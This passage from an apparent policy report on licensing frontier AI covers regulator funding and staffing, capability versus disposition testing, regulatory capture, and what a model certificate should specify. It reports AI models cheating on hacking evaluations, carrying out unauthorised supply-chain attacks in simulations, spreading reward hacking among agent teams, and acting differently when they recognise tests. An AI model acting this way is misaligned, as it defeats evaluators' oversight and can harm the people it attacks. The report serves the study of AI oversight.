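| FDA | About 20,000, before it cut some 3,500 jobs in 2025 | About $7 billion | 10 months for a standard new drug and 6 for a priority one, after a 60-day initial check |
| NRC | About 2,800 | About $950 million | At most 18 months for a new reactor, under the 2025 executive order |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About $15 million | Voluntary tests only |
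| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million | Voluntary tests only |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | No approval before release |

The figures for the FDA, the NRC and the AI Office date from 2024 and 2025. The FDA also regulates food, cosmetics and tobacco, but its work on medicines alone costs more than $2 billion a year. Many of the AI Office's staff promote the use of AI or manage research funding. In 2025 the Commission offered outside firms about €9 million to help it evaluate dangerous models.

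Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and that UK AISI has almost six times as much money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the gap at roughly tenfold, probably because it leaves out the loan.

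CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The staff CAISI does have are good, and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. But Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

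Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In June the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, MeriTalk reported. That is slightly more than UK AISI receives and about a tenth of the NRC's budget. The draft would also have had CAISI license and supervise private auditors. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their outline in November, the statement from the Office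 of Rep. Sara Jacobs included no cost estimate.

Funding doesn't help much if the agency can't offer competitive pay. Salaries for most American civil servants are capped at about $197,000, and UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies advertise research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars, not counting shares.

Computing power is a smaller problem for UK AISI, which has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA chips. In the United States, the Department of Energy has most of the government's supercomputers, which is one reason some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI there.

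### What a capable public tester can do

In December 2026 UK AISI showed how much a well-funded public tester can find out. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, which contained a weak point for models to find, this one had none that the builders knew of.

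GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to last much longer.

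The conditions favoured the models somewhat. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the results therefore do not reflect what the public version would do. A regulator could still conclude from the results that both models can break into a well-protected network without human help. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give the models its highest rating for hacking ability.

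Twelve runs of the test at the median price cost about $2,000, less than a week's pay for one of the people who built it. The larger expense was five months of specialists' time. The network may now be of little use for ranking stronger models, since two models have already beaten it every time.

### Why it is easier to test what a model can do

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence of a capability because a model cannot fake a break-in. Even if it knows it is being tested, it still has to find a way into the network. Demonstrating a capability also takes few runs, whereas ruling out rare misbehaviour takes millions. Twelve successes in twelve attempts show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model would succeed in more than about 78 per cent of such attempts (0.05 to the power 1/12 is 0.78).

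The same runs provide almost no evidence about the models' disposition, or propensity. UK AISI told the models to attack, so a perfectly aligned model with the same skills would have got the same score. To learn about disposition, testers have to give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, and work out whether it would respond the same way outside the test.

UK AISI does this too. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. The result is a warning about the model's disposition, but it is harder to interpret because models in such simulations often reason that their targets aren't real, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5.

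Public testers are therefore further along in testing capability, where the score is objective and a model gains nothing by behaving well. Even these tests need careful human attention. The institute says on its AISI blog that it found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so a tester who reads only the scores could credit a model with skills it didn't use.

### How fast the models arrive

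OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Mathrubhumi, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks later, in mid-November. At that pace, OpenAI would launch about four more models during a standard ten-month drug review, and about seven during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. UK AISI needs about twice those 11 weeks just to build a network like Zero Energy.

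Long reviews also need more people, because they overlap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. The average number of reviews in progress is the number that arrive each year times the length of each review in years. At that rate, a regulator whose reviews took ten months would have 12 or 13 under way at once. If each review needed ten full-time specialists, the regulator would need about 125 of them. With 30-day reviews, it would need about a dozen.

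UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. Four days were enough because the test network already existed and a computer could check whether the model had succeeded. A reviewer who had to study training records, question engineers and repeat a developer's alignment tests would be very unlikely to finish in four days.

The effect of a late review depends on the law. OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it once the deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. An understaffed regulator would therefore let unexamined models through under OpenAI's plan. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release,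 so the same shortage would hold up safe models.

A regulator can also lose capacity suddenly. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident with Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams then worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and most testing resumed around 1 October. GPT-6 Astra appeared during the pause. A licensing authority would have had to delay the model, approve it based on older tests, or rely on OpenAI's own.

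### Whether more staff would be enough

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of four ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The "alignment problem" of the title is that a rule may not fit the harm it is meant to prevent, or may serve one public value at the expense of another. For instance, a company may need data on people's race to check a system for bias, but privacy rules discourage it from collecting that data.

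"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" finds that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing share some practical problems. Government must coordinate and enforce the rules, the range of systems covered tends to grow, and experts disagree on what to measure. Disclosure and registration can begin before experts agree, since an agency can collect information without ruling on it. A licensing authority needs a standard for approving or rejecting a system, and an auditor needs one to audit against. Congress could address coordination and enforcement by funding an agency, and could limit the range of systems by covering only a handful of developers. Hiring more reviewers would not in itself provide an agreed measure of alignment, although some of them could do research to find one.

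Checking AI may be more work than even a large agency can handle. In 2024 Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, and two colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI used in health care needs repeated checks where it is used, because its performance can change with the patients and the setting. They warned that this effort might exceed the capacity of any current regulatory scheme. They were writing mainly about medical products, many of which have far fewer uses than a frontier model.

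### Ways to add capacity

Charging drug companies for reviews, which began in 1992, helped the FDA cut the typical review time from about two years or more to about one by the end of the decade. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was nearly $4.7 million. If AI developers paid the same fee for a total of 15 models a year, their regulator would collect about $70 million, almost five times CAISI's current funding. But about five developers would provide most of this money, whereas drug fees come from hundreds of companies. This could give those developers influence over the regulator, which might also have to lay off reviewers whenever one of them skipped a release.

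Higher pay would help with recruitment. Since 2016 the FDA has been able to pay some scientists up to $400,000 a year, the President's salary. CAISI can also hire "critical technical experts", but only a limited number, and in June Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit. Special pay has to keep rising with industry pay, and a few departures could still leave an agency without anyone who understands a particular kind of test.

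A government could instead borrow experts. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to exchange staff, and companies could lend engineers who know how frontier models work. But these engineers would take most of their knowledge with them when they left, and those on loan from a company would be reviewing either their employer or its rivals. Burns's removal, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, suggests that even a company's former employees can be politically unacceptable.

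CAISI already gets some of its tests from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI has produced a test to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale. A regulator that used such a test would have to make sure no developer had seen the questions.

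Countries can also share the work. In July UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. If one country tested for hacking and another for deception, each could build deeper expertise. But each would depend on the other to keep testing, and this summer's pause would have affected every partner that relied on UK AISI's hacking tests. Partners also need access to the models. The export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos in June could have shut out British reviewers if the US government had applied them to government testers.

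AI tools could save the most time. UK AISI has released one program that stops a test once the result is precise enough and another that helps people follow what an agent did over a long task. Models can read millions of transcripts, more than any human staff could. The FDA has given its reviewers an AI assistant called Elsa, but in 2025 some employees told CNN that it had made up studies.

An AI regulator would also face the risk that its AI assistant might come from the company under review and share the fault it was looking for. Reviewers could measure part of this risk by hiding examples of known misconduct among the transcripts the assistant reads. By the rule of three, an assistant that caught all of 60 hidden examples probably catches at least about 95 per cent of misconduct of that kind. People would still need to read a sample of the transcripts the assistant had passed, in case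 it was missing kinds of misconduct the reviewers had not thought to plant.

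## Whether the regulator would stay independent

Even a regulator with enough money and experts could gradually come to serve the companies it licenses instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture. Both supporters and opponents of AI licensing warn about it, but they disagree about whether a captured regulator would be too strict or too lenient.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. An industry that wins a subsidy has to share it with every new firm, so it would rather the government kept new firms out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but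 only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Stigler admitted that his evidence was slight, as ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, points out. By the early 1980s the United States had also abolished much of this kind of regulation, including in trucking and airlines.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more evidence. (Carpenter later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell.) They say anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing that the industry benefits isn't enough, because a good rule can benefit an industry too. Probably no case meets this standard without controversy,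 according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?* in the New Rambler Review.

Carpenter and Moss also point out that capture can weaken rules as well as keep competitors out, and that it comes in degrees. Strong capture makes a regulator worse than having none, or so bad that the government should replace it. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators are weakly captured and far fewer are strongly captured. A legislature designing an AI regulator needs to know how influence usually works, but it doesn't have to prove anyone's intent.

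### Money and jobs

Drug companies pay the FDA's review fees whether or not it approves their drugs, so the fees don't directly reward approval. But the companies have influence because they negotiate the agency's performance goals with it before each five-year renewal of the fee program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The FDA published its proposed goals for fiscal 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* state that the fees pay for services that "directly benefit fee payers".

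Many of these goals are deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to need severe safety warnings or be withdrawn. It suggests that the FDA had too little time left to settle the label and plan for the drug's risks. When Carpenter reported a similar finding in 2008, the FDA's drug chief replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. *Time Enough for Safety*, by the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, later reported errors in the 2012 data. After correcting them and accounting for other possible causes, the economists found no statistically significant effect.

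Even if the deadlines did some harm, patients probably gained more from the faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to withdrawn drugs. They deliberately made this estimate pessimistic by assuming that the fee system caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, valued the faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

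By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the fees are weak evidence of capture, because the public seems to have benefited along with the industry. AI developers would also want faster approvals, but the public would gain less from them than patients do from faster drug approvals, and could lose much more from a mistaken approval.

The prospect of a job in the industry can also influence officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Someone who reviews AI models in secret has less to gain from being tough, because future employers can't see their work as they can see a lawyer's in a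 public court case.

### Three regulators that gave way

In November 2020, the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials early because the drug seemed not to work, but a later analysis suggested that a high dose had helped patients in one of them. Ten of the eleven committee members rejected that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, and the other was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, a surrogate measure for benefit to patients, and three committee members resigned.

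A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had been in contact at least 115 times in a year, had not properly recorded all the contacts, and had written the advisory committee's briefing document together. The FDA's own review found nothing improper in the contacts. Pressure also came from patient groups, which had campaigned for the drug. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

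The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave way to the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio over an inspection deadline. In 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk from cracks on top of the reactor to inspect for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant.

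The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its rules require reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency, and paid $28 million. Even if an AI law put the burden of proof on developers, officials could reverse it in the same way once a popular model was in use.

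In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and knew less about the plants than TEPCO did. In the 1990s, officials considering whether plants should prepare for a long power failure asked the operators to write the justification for not preparing. By 2006, the regulator and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power there, but the regulator did not order TEPCO to protect the plant.

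The officials relied on the companies for information, worked closely with them, and came to see the drawbacks of saying no much as the companies did. None of these findings depends on officials having taken bribes.

### Reputation and political pressure

Regulators also have reasons to resist pressure from companies. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, although the company that wanted to sell it contacted the agency about 50 times. Frequent contact like Biogen's is therefore not in itself evidence of capture.

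Carpenter argues that the FDA's concern for its reputation explains much of its behaviour. Doctors and patients trust its approvals, which gives it power, and approving a dangerous drug would damage that trust. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. This would be a bigger problem for AI. Developers would complain about a late approval the same day, whereas a misaligned model might behave well for years.

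Companies can also benefit from a regulator that people trust. In 2020, when President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the November election, the White House held up FDA guidance that called for about two months of safety follow-up. The FDA published the requirement anyway in a briefing document. Nine vaccine makers had already promised not to seek approval before large trials showed their vaccines were safe and effective, since few people would take a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed.

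Political pressure can be dangerous even without industry involvement. A president might want a quick approval before an election or summit, or want to punish a company. Fixed terms give commissioners only limited protection. Trump dismissed Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson in June 2025, four years before his term ended.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asking which kinds of industry influence mattered most in the United States. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

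| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards particular risks and remedies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academia | Fund researchers and provide computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Use their technical and social prestige | 7 |
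| Media | Shape news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviews took place in early 2024, before there was much AI law to enforce, so they provide little evidence of how an AI regulator would behave.

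In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways of influencing regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. As they acknowledge, the count doesn't measure how much capture there is. The national interest was one of the most common justifications in the articles.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in an industry that changes quickly, knows much more than its regulator and concentrates its resources in a few firms. All of this is true of frontier AI. The American government also buys AI models and wants to stay ahead of China, so officials might favour approval even if no company lobbied them. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't define this as capture, because the industry wouldn't have caused it, but the public would be no safer. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted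 and regulated nuclear power. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

Other groups could push the regulator to be too strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many others, who might want a central regulator to restrict AI.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

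Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer picks its own auditor from those the government has licensed. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The SAFE draft avoids this problem by using government evaluators.

Suppose an auditor has *n* clients, each paying the same fee. If it fails one client's model, it may lose 1/*n* of its income. If it passes a bad model and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all its income. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore be lenient whenever the chance of discovery was below 1/*n*. That threshold is 1 per cent with 100 clients, but 20 per cent with five, which is about the number of frontier developers.

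In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding of such a body with the way banks paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.

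Auditors may have personal ties to developers even if they take no money from them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has worked for both OpenAI and CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Critics also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI risk. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to test models.

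A rule against any past connection with a developer would exclude many of the people who could find a hidden fault. But a judge married to a company's board member would normally not hear that company's case, and a regulator could apply the same rule without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry.

### Whether leading companies want protection

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation at the expense of start-ups. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. A year later, Hashim made the opposite charge, that Anthropic's business interests had led it to propose a bill that was too weak. Anthropic suggested that later proposals would deal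 with some of the criticisms.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that warn of capture in order to avoid regulation. Looking at whom a rule would cover and what it would cost them is more useful than looking at which companies support it. The July FRONTIER Act requires audits only of the richest developers, so it would do little to keep small firms out.

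A rule against open-weight models would more plausibly protect the leading companies. If a licence required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, nobody could license an open-weight model, and companies that sell access to closed models would lose their cheapest competitors. Stigler described butter producers who wanted the government to suppress margarine for the same reason. Such a rule also has a serious safety argument behind it, so the regulator would have to show that the danger justified it.

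### Safeguards

Congress lets the FDA collect its fees only if taxpayer funding stays above a set level, according to the American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. That stops the fees from replacing public money. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests going further for AI. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, but no industry money would go to the people who decide what counts as safe.

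American law stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. A longer cooling-off period, or a ban on working for any developer, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Either rule would also deter many of the engineers an AI regulator most needs, so a ban on working only for companies whose models the person had reviewed seems a better compromise.

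If the regulator published its reviewers' dissents, officials would find it harder to overrule the reviewers without a good reason. The FDA released its own statistician's objections to aducanumab. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later made its own assessment and paid for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Dissents are most useful when another institution can act on them, as Medicare could, and AI doesn't yet have such an institution.

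Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. The laboratories have the expertise and strong reasons to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to steal ideas. A review by another country's public testers would avoid some of these problems.

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a common pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

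An AI regulator could assign auditors and pool their fees in the same way, so that an auditor would lose no income by failing a model. It could not copy the repeat measurements, because alignment cannot be measured the way chimney smoke can. But it could test the auditors by secretly including models with planted faults among those they audit, and drop any auditor that kept missing the faults.

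## What an approval could say, and for how long

A regulator with good evidence and honest auditors would still have to specify what it had approved. Existing regulators approve a named product for a stated use under stated conditions, and they have rules for when the product or its use changes.

### How existing approvals handle change

The FDA approves a drug only for the uses on its label. Doctors can generally still prescribe it for another disease or at another dose, but the agency has not found it safe and effective for that "off-label" use, as the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* reports estimates of 12 to 38 per cent for the off-label share of prescriptions from doctors' offices.

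Off-label prescribing helps some patients who have no approved treatment, but common practice can be wrong. One of the FDA's examples is the use of newer antipsychotics for behaviour problems. In 2005 the agency warned that elderly patients with dementia who took these drugs died at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of patients on a placebo.

A general-purpose model would have far more off-label uses than any drug. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can block some of them, for instance by withholding a tool, whereas a drug company cannot control how a pill is used after selling it.

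The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets reactor owners make many changes to a licensed plant without asking the NRC first. They need a licence amendment if a change would, for example, increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible. Owners judge this themselves, but they must record their reasons and report their changes at least every two years.

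An AI regulator could borrow the test about new types of accident. A model that gains internet access can do kinds of harm it couldn't do before, so its developer would need new approval. The test about frequency would be much harder to apply, because a reactor owner checks each change against a detailed safety analysis and AI developers have nothing comparable.

The FDA can agree in advance to changes in an AI medical device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A change needs no new review if it is in the plan and passes the agreed tests. According to Healthcare Dive, it must also stay within the device's intended use. Healthcare Dive also reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised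 any adaptive AI device.

The U.S. Code also protects against gradual drift. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Without such a rule, small changes can add up. If each update to an AI model were allowed to raise its rate of misconduct by 10 per cent over the previous version, the rate after 20 updates could be 6.7 times the original (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

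### When the approved model changes

A regulator can detect retraining by comparing the model's parameters with the version it approved, but it can't easily know how much to retest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. A regulator that retested only the behavior the developer meant to change would have missed this.

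If a developer retrains a model during the review, *Certified Safe* would require the developer to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. After release, the model could stay in use while the developer retrained it to fix a fault and repeated some of the tests. This would avoid delaying repairs, but users would have the altered model before the checks were finished.

An approval has to list the model's tools and memory too, since they can change what it does while its parameters stay the same. It also needs to limit how many copies can run, because the total harm from a rare fault grows with that number.

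Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time, and a choice that is sensible for one agent can be poor when every copy makes it. In one experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents saw the same record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs every agent in the group chose the same option.

### What a certificate for one agent says about a group

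In November 2026 Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a set of experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code just to get past it. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. The model's parameters were the same in both cases.

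Part of the difference came from a sentence telling teams that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 44 per cent cheated without seeing anyone else cheat. But only 4 per cent of agents cheated when their teammates' record contained only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this did not fully stop cheating from spreading. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 34 per cent cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

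In the experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An approval that allowed memory would therefore need to specify the kind of memory.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Other OpenAI models copied cheats too, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. A regulator could use a test like this to tell models apart, but should use several versions of the test, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

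Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent when no agent sets a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had one target for catching cases and another for saving money, and could not meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of nine agents than for programs written by a single agent. When the same model built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams did only 3 points worse.

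In the sepsis task, agents in teams mostly kept to their own part. They tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and giving the team a written safety specification helped most.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that groups got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. But in a task about booking urgent clinic appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of teams running Claude Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

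A certificate for one agent is therefore weak evidence about a group. A regulator could certify a whole team, including its roles, shared records and reviewers, as the NRC licenses whole nuclear plants rather than individual parts. This would work for a team that one company assembles, but not for agents from different companies that meet online. Twenty approved models can form 190 different pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting differences in their tools or instructions. A regulator could instead put each model in a team with an agent planted to cheat, and see whether the model copies the cheating, reports it or ignores it. This would take less work than testing every combination.

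### Models outside the approval

*Certified Safe* considers unapproved internal use one of the most serious enforcement problems, because a developer could finish a supervised training run, secretly copy the model and use it to help its own engineers. One of its remedies is to protect whistleblowers like the Volkswagen employee who defied supervisors and told regulators about the emissions software. A law could also require approval before internal use, as the SAFE draft does. But developers have to run a model to test it, so the law would need to define when testing becomes internal use.

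Withdrawing approval achieves little if nobody can take the product back. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide. No agency could recover every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an expiry date would have little effect on anyone running a private copy. Some users will also retrain the model, and the approval would not cover their versions, so before release the regulator would have to judge the worst versions that people could plausibly make.

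A country can require foreign developers to get approval before selling to its residents, but it can't easily control how they use their models at home. If a foreign model has open weights, the regulator can test it without the developer's help, but without the training records. Approved agents will also meet unapproved ones online and might copy their misconduct, as Vaid's agents did with their teammates.

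### Two model certificates

Suppose a developer applies for approval of an invented coding model called Larch 4.1. A limited certificate might read:

> The developer may release Larch 4.1, in the exact version that the annex identifies, with the tools and instructions in the annex. Customers may use the model to write and repair business software if a person reviews every change before it takes effect. The model may not keep memory between tasks or work with other AI agents, and no more than 10,000 copies may run at once. Examiners gave the model 30,000 independent tasks typical of this use and found no sabotage or false reports. These results do not rule out misconduct on up to 1 task in 10,000, or misconduct in other situations, and the model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Each month the developer must have people read 3,000 randomly chosen task records. The developer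 must report any sabotage or false report within 72 hours. This approval ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or its instructions. The regulator may suspend it at any time.

An alignment certificate would be shorter:

> Larch is aligned. It reliably pursues what its developer and users legitimately intend, including in new situations and when nobody is watching.

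A regulator could support every clause of the limited certificate with evidence that it knows how to collect.

| Clause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. Version | A match between the parameters the examiners tested and those on the developer's servers, with surprise checks for substitution |
| 2. Use and limits | Tests under the same limits, and records showing that the developer enforces them and customers review the changes |
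| 3. Tests | Complete transcripts, a check of the scoring, and proof that the tasks were independent and typical |
| 4. Residual doubts | The statistical limit from the number of tests, and experiments on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises one |
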